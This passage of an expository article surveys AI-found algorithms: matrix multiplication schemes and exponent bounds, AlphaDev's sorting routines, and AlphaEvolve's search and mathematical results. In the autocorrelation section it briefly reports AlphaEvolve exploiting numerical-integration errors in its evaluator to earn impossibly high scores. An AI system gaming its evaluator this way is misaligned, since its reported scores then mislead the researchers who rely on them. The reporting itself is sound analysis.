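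How the schemes rank by error bound depends on how you measure the size of the input matrices. If you use the square root of the sum of their squared entries, the exponent in the bound is 2.772 for Strassen's scheme, 2.628 for the first rational scheme and 2.335 for the new one. If you use the largest entry instead, Strassen's exponent of 3.585 is slightly better than the new scheme's 3.605. In tests on random matrices, the new scheme was more accurate than the earlier fast ones, even when the researchers judged it by the largest error. In their variants with the fewest operations, the new scheme and the first rational scheme both need about 7 times *n* to the power 2.792 operations.

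AlphaTensor's standard reward would be −48 for the complex scheme and for both rational ones. It did not measure any of the differences between them that determine whether someone would want to use them.

| Matrix size | Multiplications | Source | Where it works | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | Strassen, 1969 | Any number system | 2.807 |
| 4×4 | 49 | Strassen's method, used twice | Any number system | 2.807 |
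| 4×4 | 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Modulo 2 | 2.777 |
| 4×4 | 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Complex numbers | 2.792 |
| 4×4 | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | Wherever you can divide by 2 | 2.792 |
| 5×5 | 96 | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Modulo 2 | 2.836 |
| 5×5 | 95 | Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022 | Modulo 2 | 2.829 |

### The first improvement in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues describe the scheme over the complex numbers as the "first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". The claim would be false without "in this setting", because AlphaTensor had already beaten Strassen's 49 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2.

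People had also multiplied 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications long before. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and add that those earlier methods can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. A trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 shows why. It rests on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, so it needs two products of the form (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), which makes 32 for all 16 entries. The corrections a₁a₂ depend only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so they add 8 multiplications for the four rows and 8 for the four columns, bringing the total to 48. This method dates from a year before Strassen's paper. But it assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers and generally false for matrices, so it fails when the entries are matrix blocks.

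Even the narrower claim is open to dispute, because Dumas and colleagues note that another paper had previously announced a similar 48-multiplication scheme, also over the complex numbers. Unlike AlphaEvolve's scheme, that one can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

### Lowering the exponent by optimisation

The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, is the smallest power of *n* that any method can approach as the matrices grow. It can't be less than 2, because the result has *n*² entries. Many researchers hoped it was exactly 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," the computer scientist Chris Umans said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021).

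The schemes from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve never came near the record for the matrix multiplication exponent ω. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the bound as 2.796 in 1978 and 2.7799 in 1979, so a 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices would have held the record for about a year. By 1990 the bound had fallen to 2.3755. Over the next 35 years it fell by only about 0.004, to 2.371339.

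All the improvements in that long stretch came from the laser method. Researchers start from an array that takes little computation, take a high power of it, and extract many separate matrix products from the result. How much they can extract depends on many adjustable parameters. Every valid choice of parameters provably gives an upper bound on ω, so a computer can search for choices that give a tighter bound.

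In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They rewrote the problem so that they could use gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, on parallel hardware. This let them take the method one level deeper, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. Gradient descent with a human-designed procedure gave about 60% of the improvement, and refining the procedure with AlphaEvolve gave the rest.

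In a paper dated 6 October, Zadeh reduced the bound to 2.37115924. He used symmetries to cut the number of parameters to 212,820, rescaled them so the optimiser could adjust even those with very weak effects, and confirmed the result with a separate exact verifier.

These gains are tiny. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 reduces the leading power of *n* by about 0.2%, and Zadeh's further step reduces it by about 0.02%. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that a broad class of such methods can't get the exponent below about 2.3078 with any choice of parameters.

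### From polynomials to 9/4

OpenAI's model got below that limit with a different construction. A manuscript from late September 2026 gave a bound of 2.258 over the complex numbers, and another, dated 2 October, gave 2.25. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explain the argument and extend it to every field (a number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing).

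The argument starts from the fact that polynomials can be multiplied with fewer multiplications than the ordinary method takes. That method takes four to multiply p₀ + p₁*x* by q₀ + q₁*x*, but the three products p₀q₀, p₁q₁ and (p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁) are enough, since subtracting the first two from the third leaves the middle coefficient. In general, if the two polynomials have *a* and *b* coefficients, *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications suffice instead of *ab*. You evaluate both polynomials at that many points, multiply the values, and find the polynomial that passes through the results.

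The proof turns these cheap products into matrix products. In the simplest case, the two are the same thing, because multiplying a polynomial by a constant is just multiplying a list of numbers by one number. Two rules reduce larger cases to this one. Both apply to a group of products that share one polynomial *f*, which has *a* coefficients:

- Two products of *f* with polynomials that have *b* coefficients can do the work of one product with *b* + 1 coefficients and one with *b* − 1.
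- One product of *f* with a polynomial that has 3*b* + *a* − 1 coefficients can do the work of three products with *b* coefficients, one of them in a rearranged form where an input and the output trade places.

Suppose *f* has two coefficients and you start with four products of *f* with other two-coefficient polynomials. Three uses of the first rule turn them into one product with four coefficients, one with two coefficients, and two with one coefficient each. The second rule then splits the four-coefficient product into three small matrix products, each with a single coefficient. Two come from the ends of the four-coefficient polynomial. The third is possible only because the rule allows an error that can be made as small as you like, and such errors don't change the exponent.

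The rules can be combined in infinitely many ways, and the proof uses Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum to find the best one. The theory covers all ways of giving arrays a value that adds and multiplies as the arrays do and never increases when one array is converted into another. The largest value that a matrix multiplication array can have determines the exponent. The polynomial rules limit all such values at once, and together they give 9/4 for the exponent.

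So the jump came from new algebraic identities, while the optimisers had been looking for better parameters within an old construction. The new proof also improves on the laser method for rectangular matrices. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an *n*²×*n* matrix by an *n*×*n*² matrix takes little more than *n*⁴ operations, which is nearly the minimum because the result has *n*⁴ entries.

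Other researchers soon gave their own versions. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, spelled out an algorithm, and Rafael Pass found an elementary, constructive proof. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) avoids the asymptotic spectrum and uses older tools from the laser method. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the polynomial rules can give an exponent below 9/4, but left open whether some other method could.

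### Why no method can do better

OpenAI's model answered this question. A 111-page manuscript dated 24 November proves that ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, is exactly 9/4 over every field, so the hope for an exponent of 2 was wrong. The best earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5*n*², were constant multiples of *n*² and did not rule out an exponent of 2.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the proof, which works by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, you could use it to shrink certain networks of small arrays that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the step would make the networks smaller and smaller. But companion manuscripts prove that their size can't fall below a certain limit, so no such algorithm exists.

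The number 9/4 comes from a geometric argument. Matrix multiplication involves three matrices, two inputs and a result, and each pair shares an index. The proof places the matrices at points in a space and gives each shared index a weight that grows with the distance between its two points. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) gives the deciding case, in which the points are the tips of a tripod with three arms of length 1. Each pair of tips is 2 apart, so the distances add up to 6. In the same space, a bit shared among all three points has weight 8/3, which serves as the unit of weight. Dividing 6 by 8/3 gives 9/4.

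The manuscript also gives a lower bound for multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices, which is *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For 4×4 matrices the bound is only 12, so it doesn't settle whether fewer than 48 multiplications are possible in ordinary arithmetic.

OpenAI published a formal proof in Lean alongside the manuscript. According to Maier, the proof covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, and it counts every operation equally. Each program must compute the matrix product as an exact polynomial identity. The Lean theorem states that the exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field, and the proof also covers rectangular matrices. It does not cover programs that divide, or the bound for each size. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields can avoid division without raising the exponent.

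Other researchers began building on the result within days. Zhou uses the exact value to settle further questions about how much computation array operations require, and *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors* (2026) starts from it to study larger networks. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its other manuscripts over a sign error, but those were in algebraic geometry and had no formal proofs.

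### Why chips are no faster

An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become arbitrarily large. It doesn't give the constant factor or the matrix size at which a method starts to need less work than the ordinary one. The laser method reaches its bounds only by taking very high powers of its starting array, and Davis calls the resulting algorithms "completely impractical". The 9/4 proof also relies on high powers, and Maier expects it to have no effect on practical computing.

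The lower bound doesn't change any running time either, since it only limits what future algorithms can achieve. Both bounds count arithmetic operations, but the speed of a real chip also depends on moving data in and out of memory. AlphaTensor's second reward, unlike its first, took this into account.

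## How much faster are AlphaDev's sorting routines, and for which inputs?

DeepMind published AlphaDev eight months after AlphaTensor, and it also searched for code that runs faster on real chips. Its routines sort three, four or five numbers in about 50% to 80% less time than the C++ library code they replaced. For a list of 262,144 numbers, the reduction is below 3%, and in one test the new code was slower.

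### Why libraries have special code for short lists

Most sorting functions break a long list into shorter ones. Quicksort, for example, picks one item, moves the smaller items to one side of it and the larger items to the other, then does the same with each side. When a piece has only a few items, splitting it further takes more time than it saves, so the function switches to a routine written for that length. Sorting one long list can call these routines many thousands of times.

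An assembly instruction is a single step for the processor. AlphaDev's routines for a fixed number of items need only three kinds of instruction. A move copies a value, a compare records which of two values is larger, and a conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. The processor compares values in registers, a few storage slots inside it.

Ordinary sorting code uses branches, which jump to different instructions depending on a comparison. A processor predicts each branch so that it can start the next instructions early, and a wrong prediction wastes that work. Code with conditional moves instead runs the same instructions every time, so the processor has no branches to predict. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, used such code to sort the short pieces in quicksort. It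 ran significantly faster, although no real advantage was expected from the number of comparisons and swaps.

### AlphaDev's game

Each move in AlphaDev's game adds one instruction to the end of a program. The neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after the program runs on test lists. The evaluator scores the program's output against the correctly sorted lists, then combines that score with either a penalty for each instruction or a measured running time.

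Each timing run sorted 10,000 lists of random integers. These runs are slow, so the network also learned to predict running times, and Mankowitz and colleagues had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated.

When optimizing for length, AlphaDev found routines that sort three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the best human routines. For four numbers, it matched the human routine's 28 instructions.

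### The instruction AlphaDev removed

Call the three numbers A, B and C. The standard routine is a sorting network, which compares pairs in a fixed order and swaps any pair that is in the wrong order:

1. Compare B and C, so that B ≤ C.
2. Compare A and C, so that the largest number is in last place.
3. Compare the two numbers in first and second place.

Each step takes four instructions: a copy, a compare and two conditional moves. The copy is necessary because the first conditional move overwrites a value that the second one needs. The three steps take 12 instructions, and reading the numbers from memory and writing them back takes another 6, for a total of 18.

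In step 3, the standard routine compares B with the smaller of A and C. AlphaDev's routine compares B with the original A, which it keeps in a separate register. It already has both values it might need to overwrite, so it can leave out the copy.

The result is the same because step 1 ensures that B ≤ C. If A ≤ C, the smaller of A and C is A, so both routines make the same comparison. If A > C, then A is also larger than B, so B comes first in both routines.

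For the list 9, 4, 7, step 1 changes nothing, and step 2 puts 9 last and 7 first. The standard routine then compares 7 with 4, while AlphaDev's compares 9 with 4, and both finish with 4, 7, 9. Without step 1, the shortcut would fail on some lists. It would turn 9, 7, 4 into 7, 4, 9.

### When passing every test is a proof

The behavior of a routine made only of moves, compares and conditional moves depends only on the order of the numbers, so it handles the lists 1, 2, 3 and 10, 200, 3,000 in the same way. One test for each possible order therefore covers every list. Three numbers have 13 possible orders: 6 with all the numbers different, 6 with exactly two equal, and 1 with all three equal. A routine that passes these 13 tests sorts any three numbers correctly, so the evaluator's correctness test is exact. Four numbers need 75 tests, five need 541 and six need 4,683.

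The tests include equal numbers because a routine can sort every list of different numbers correctly and still fail when two numbers are equal. For example, suppose a routine for two numbers writes A then B to the output if A is smaller, and B then A if A is larger. It sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly, but writes nothing for 5, 5. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, tested their routines only on lists of different numbers, arguing that this was enough because the order of equal items doesn't matter. Their argument has a gap, since the two-number example uses only instructions that they allow, but this doesn't mean that any of their routines fails.

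A sorting network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list, which is known as the zero-one principle. The principle doesn't hold for assembly programs in general. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program with 26 instructions that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved that the principle does hold if the program uses conditional moves only in certain ways. With that restriction, a program that sorts six numbers needs 64 tests instead of 4,683, and AlphaDev could then save three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

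Passing the tests proves much less when a program can use fixed numbers or do arithmetic. A program that treats values above 1,000 differently could pass every test on small numbers and still fail on larger ones. AlphaDev also produced a routine for decoding VarInts, a compact format for storing whole numbers, that ran about three times as fast as the human-written version. The evaluator checked this routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases, which is good evidence that it works but doesn't prove that it works for every input.

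### Gains by list length

Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++ and timed them inside the sorting function of libc++, a widely used version of the C++ standard library that later adopted the routines. The table shows how much less time it took to sort 32-bit integers with the new routines than with the old ones.

| Items in the list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
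|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 64 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | No significant change |

DeepMind announced gains of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. A 70% cut in time makes a routine more than three times as fast. The 1.7% matches the ARM result in the table, but the figure varied with the processor and the type of number. With 64-bit whole numbers, the AMD processor took 2.8% less time on the longest list. With decimal numbers, the Intel processor took 1.2% more time, and it showed no gain at any tested length of 16 items or more.

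The gains shrink on long lists because most of the work goes into splitting the list, a step AlphaDev's routines don't affect. LLVM, the open-source project that maintains libc++, separately rewrote that step and reported up to 50% better performance when sorting numbers.

Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gains on short lists to both the branch-free code and the instruction saved in step 3, but the branch-free code probably accounts for most of them. On lists of four numbers, AlphaDev saved no instructions compared with the best human network, yet the time still fell by 58% to 70%. The old library routines contained branches, so a branch-free human network would probably have achieved much of the same gain.

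### Hashing

AlphaDev also sped up a hash function, which turns a key such as a customer's name into a code that a program uses to find the matching record. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the new version was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Their example key, "Jane Doe", is 8 bytes long at one byte per character, so it falls just below that range. They don't say which processors or keys they used to measure the gain.

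### Shorter routines for three numbers

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two programs that sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. A month earlier, Mankowitz and colleagues had said their exhaustive search proved that no such program exists.

The shorter program has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger with the third. If the third is smaller, it swaps them and returns to the start of the loop. The processor runs 10 instructions if the third number is at least as large as the other two, and 20 if it isn't. The program therefore often runs more instructions than AlphaDev's 17, and it has a branch whose outcome the processor must predict.

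Neri's other program has 15 instructions and no branches. It combines the results of three comparisons into one number, then looks up each item's position in a small table. It uses arithmetic instructions outside the set that AlphaDev used.

Ullrich and Hack confirmed the original claim for programs made only of moves, compares and conditional moves. They found that the shortest such program for sorting three numbers has 11 instructions, which matches AlphaDev's total of 17 once the six instructions that read and write memory are added. For four numbers, a two-week search ruled out every program with 19 instructions. The minimum is therefore 20, which the standard sorting network already achieves, so AlphaDev could not have shortened it.

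Ullrich and Hack use a conventional search that builds programs one instruction at a time and merges those that behave identically. On an ordinary computer, it found a routine for sorting three numbers in 97 milliseconds, four in 2.4 seconds and five in 11 minutes. AlphaDev took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours for the same three tasks on Google's specialised chips. The fast runs discard unpromising programs and can miss some of the shortest ones, but for three numbers Ullrich and Hack also ran the search without discarding these programs and listed every solution.

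### Why the shortest routine may not be the fastest

Mankowitz and colleagues measured correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 between program length and running time for branch-free programs. Routines that accept lists of varying length need branches, and for these the correlation fell to 0.65 for up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five. Among the routines for up to five items, longer programs tended to be faster.

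When AlphaDev optimized for length, it found a program for sorting up to five items with 63 instructions, compared with 115 for the human version. When it optimized for measured time instead, its best program was 5.8% faster than the human one. On a problem from a programming competition, AlphaDev's program was longer than the human one, with 29 instructions compared with 13, but it was faster because it used additions and subtractions in place of slow multiplications.

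Even branch-free programs of the same length can differ widely in speed. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 programs they found that sort three numbers in the minimum of 11 instructions, and the slowest took nearly twice as long as the fastest. A processor can carry out several instructions at once if none depends on another's result, so a program with a long chain of dependent instructions runs more slowly than one with shorter chains.

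Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. On an AMD and an Intel processor, with two compilers, AlphaDev's routine took 7% to 29% longer than Neri's. His tests drew equally from all 13 possible orders, so more than half the lists contained repeated numbers. The repeats probably made little difference, because both routines run the same instructions whatever the order.

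The choice of instructions can matter more than their arrangement. Many processors have instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two values, but AlphaDev's game didn't include them. Ullrich and Hack used them to implement a standard sorting network, which sorted three numbers in 5.3 milliseconds per test run, compared with 5.8 for the best of the 5,602 programs. A search with these instructions found a program that took 4.6 milliseconds.

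### From three numbers to whole lists

The routine that is fastest on its own may not be the best one inside a larger sort, where the surrounding code competes for the same registers and other resources. Ullrich and Hack timed the routines for sorting three numbers alone, then inside quicksort and mergesort (which sorts the two halves of a list and merges them). They used random lists of up to 20,000 items. The times are in milliseconds.

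| Three-number routine | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Handwritten C++ with swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| Standard library sort | 29.0 | 810 | 1,359 |
| Slowest of the 5,602 | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |

AlphaDev's routine beat Neri's when run alone but lost to it inside both larger sorts. Each entry is the best of its author's routines for that test, and the instruction counts show that Neri's best changed from the 18-instruction routine to the 15-instruction one with the lookup table. The top row's true lead over AlphaDev is probably somewhat smaller than measured, because reporting the fastest of 5,602 timed programs favours those with lucky timings.

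All of these tests used random lists, as did the integer tests that LLVM reports for the change to its library. In real programs, lists are often partly sorted, and the gain can be quite different. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's routines inside quicksort on both kinds of list. On random lists, using the routines for three to eight items made quicksort about 1.25 times as fast for lists of 10,000 items, and the advantage shrank as the lists grew. Using only the routines for three to five items made almost no difference.

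On already sorted lists of 10,000 items, the routines for three to five items gave a speed-up of 1.5 times. From 25,000 to a million items, the routines for six to eight items did better, with a speed-up of around 1.5 times. If branch prediction were the only factor, branch-free code should gain less on sorted lists, because processors predict branches well on sorted data.

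## How does AlphaEvolve search, and what has it found in mathematics?

AlphaTensor searched only for ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on any problem for which someone can write an evaluator and a rough first program. On the mathematical problems its developers reported, it usually matched the best known answer and sometimes improved on it, mostly by a small margin.

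### One round of the search

The user supplies the evaluator and a complete program to start from. The program can be very crude, with functions that just return a constant. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. Novikov and colleagues describe a round as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
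2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add equations or whole research papers. A language model also suggests instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database.
3. A language model proposes edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives the text that should replace it, so the model can change a few lines without rewriting the file.
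4. The evaluator runs the new program on small, easy tests first. Only programs that do well go on to harder ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The original system used two Google models. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The program that found the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices took 15 edits to produce.

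Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even when they cared about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, so including them in the same prompt leads to more varied proposals. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, but its grades are opinions and can't prove anything.

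The database combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each type. An unusual program can therefore stay in the database without having the highest score overall.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Marked blocks in a file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
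| Language model | Small and trained only on code; larger ones didn't help | Large general models; better ones give better results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background |
| Scores | One | One or more |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |

### Search mode and generalizer mode

Asking a language model for a program usually costs far more than scoring a graph, so if each program builds one graph, as in FunSearch, a conventional search can test far more graphs for the same money. Georgiev and colleagues address this with "search mode", in which each candidate program is itself a search. The program receives the best construction found so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds, in which it can try millions of variations. Its score is that of the best construction it finds.

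In the five-vertex problem, for example, a hill-climbing program that starts from the 5-cycle would still score 5. A program that sometimes accepts a worse graph could reach 6, so AlphaEvolve would favour it in later rounds.

The best programs make large changes to the starting construction early on, then fine adjustments as it improves. A series of programs often produces the final construction, so the last one might not be able to build it from scratch. The programs are also hard to interpret, although anyone can still study and check the construction.

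In generalizer mode, one program has to solve the problem for every size. The evaluator runs it on a range of sizes and combines the results. The line of code that joins odd-numbered vertices to even-numbered ones is a general solution. A program that works for every size tested could still fail for others, so a general result also needs a proof.

The two modes gave different results on a version of the Kakeya needle problem. The task is to slide *n* thin triangles, each leaning at a different angle, along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a standard construction by the mathematician Keich within 5 to 10 rounds for the values of *n* tested. In generalizer mode, its first programs did worse than Keich's construction when *n* was large. Keich's construction requires *n* to be a power of 2, but after the researchers suggested it in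 the prompt, AlphaEvolve adapted it to other values of *n*.

### More than 50 problems, then 67

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting each time from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases, beat it in about 20%, and fell short in about 5%.

The 20% applies to the problems the researchers chose, which ask for a construction, not to open problems in general. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the ones that led to discoveries. On the other hand, many of the constructions that AlphaEvolve only matched are probably already the best possible.

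The improvements ranged from less than 0.001% to about 1.5%. One of the largest was for packing 12 hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger hexagon, whose side length fell from 4 to 3.942. The smallest was for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups so that, when every member of the second group is subtracted from every member of the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on that count, as a fraction of *n*, from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

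Six months later, Gómez-Serrano and Tao co-wrote the larger survey with Georgiev and others, which covers 67 problems. It includes every problem they tried, even briefly. AlphaEvolve found the best known solution in most cases and a better one in several, but the survey gives no percentages. Some of the problems were already solved, so AlphaEvolve could at best find the known answer again.

One of the failures was the first problem they attempted, which asks how large a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself can be kept for every shift between 0 and 1. They hadn't yet thought of search mode, so they asked AlphaEvolve for the function directly. It kept finding irregular functions that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration and earned impossibly high scores. Earlier work had placed the answer between 0.37 and 0.411, and AlphaEvolve didn't improve either bound. *An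 improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) has since raised the lower bound, using an exact calculation with polynomials.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly, so a search can improve it gradually. It is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, which a mathematician could also have found with enough time. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

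### Kakeya sets: from a program to a formal proof

The Kakeya problem here concerns the points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime number and arithmetic is modulo *p*. For *p* = 3 in two dimensions, these points form the three-by-three grid from the cap set problem. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains at least one full line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest one.

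The grid has four directions, with three parallel lines in each. You can remove any two points, because they break at most two of the three lines in each direction. If you remove any three, they lie on three different lines in some direction, so no full line is left in that direction. The smallest Kakeya set in the grid therefore has 7 points.

Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average size of its sets, suitably scaled, over many large primes. In three dimensions, one of AlphaEvolve's constructions has

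*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The previous best bound had the same first two terms, plus an unspecified error of at most a constant times *p*, so the improvement is slight.

The evaluator could test the construction for only a limited number of primes. To cover the rest, the researchers used two other Google systems:

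1. They gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a reasoning system, which derived the formula for the size of the set and a proof that the construction works.
2. They compared the formula with the sizes of the sets that the program had built for several primes. A match gave them some confidence in the proof.
3. In one case, they had AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, turn Deep Think's argument into a proof in Lean. This removed any remaining doubt.

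The last step worked because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found sets with about *p*⁴/8 + 19*p*³/32 + 11*p*²/16 points, with an error that grows no faster than *p*^(3/2). Deep Think's proof showed that the exact size depends on elliptic curves, a type of equation whose number of solutions modulo *p* varies irregularly from prime to prime. So there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers had to check it by hand, and they also checked a five-dimensional construction by hand.

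The four-dimensional construction is also close to one already in the literature. After a simple change of variables, the two are identical outside a three-dimensional slice. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, although it may have been in the training data of its language models.

### How a function proves an upper bound

The researchers used search mode for a problem about autocorrelation. Take a function *f* that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution is

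(*f* ∗ *f*)(*t*) = ∫ *f*(*t* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*.

If the area under *f* is 1, you can think of *f* as the probability distribution of a random number. Then *f* ∗ *f* is the distribution of the sum of two such numbers, drawn independently. The problem is to make the peak of this distribution as low as possible. The sum always falls between −1/2 and 1/2, an interval of length 1, so the peak can't be lower than 1.

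Let *C* be the largest constant for which the peak of *f* ∗ *f* is always at least *C* times the square of the area under *f*. The ratio of peak to squared area for any particular function is then an upper bound on *C*. Mathematicians study *C* because it helps bound the size of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum.

The searches use step functions, which are constant on each of *n* equal pieces of the interval. *EvoDuet* (2026), which describes a system that evolves web searches alongside solutions, gives the score as 2*n* times the largest entry of the heights' convolution, divided by the square of their sum. Take three steps with heights 8, 4 and 3. The entries of the convolution are:

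- 8×8 = 64
- 8×4 + 4×8 = 64
- 8×3 + 4×4 + 3×8 = 64
- 4×3 + 3×4 = 24
- 3×3 = 9

The largest entry is 64 and the heights add up to 15, so the score is 6 × 64 / 15², or about 1.707. This proves that *C* is at most 1.707, whereas a single step gives the weaker bound of 2. The evaluator only needs to check the points that these entries describe, because *f* ∗ *f* is a straight line between them and can't peak higher there.

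You can add more steps, choosing each height so that the next entry is also 64. The score then falls towards π/2, or about 1.571. This was once conjectured to be the true value of *C*, but ten well-chosen steps are enough to get below it. By 2010, the mathematicians Máté Matolcsi and Carlos Vinuesa had reduced the bound to 1.5098. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053 in May 2025, using 600 steps. It reached 1.5032 that November, after the researchers told it about a method Matolcsi and Vinuesa had used.

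### Systems that learn during the search

AlphaEvolve uses scores to improve its language models' prompts, but it doesn't train the models. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains the model during the search. In each of 50 steps, an open model writes 512 programs, the evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is its score and β controls how strongly the training favours the best attempts. FunSearch uses a formula of the same form to choose programs for its prompts.

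TTT-Discover started from random functions and lowered the bound on *C* to 1.50286, using a function with 30,000 steps. ThetaEvolve, which also trains its model, had reached 1.50314 by refining AlphaEvolve's function. For Erdős's problem, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's problem without training the model. The best of 25,600 independent attempts from the same model reached 0.380906. On the autocorrelation problem, the best of 25,600 attempts reached only 1.51004, slightly worse than the bound from 2010.

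Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced the training with a written memory. At regular intervals, the model records practical lessons from recent attempts, including failures, and ideas from the edits that raised a score. It adapts some of these ideas to other programs. With the same model as TTT-Discover, this method lowered the bound on *C* to 1.502745 and the bound for Erdős's problem to 0.380862. With neither training nor memory, the model reached a bound of 1.505966 on *C*. In tests on a smaller model, the memory needed over 80% less computation than training. These are the best scores found, and the gaps between methods are small enough that luck may explain some of them.

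Other systems changed different parts of the search:

- *ImprovEvolve* (2026) evolves programs that alternately improve a construction and disturb it, so that the search can escape from a dead end.
- *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, where AI agents from different groups post solutions on a public leaderboard and build on one another's work.
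- *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) mixes cheap and expensive models. The cheap ones were good enough to write a basic program, but getting close to the known upper limits took stronger ones.

The table shows the best values these systems reported for *C* and for a second autocorrelation constant, where higher is better.

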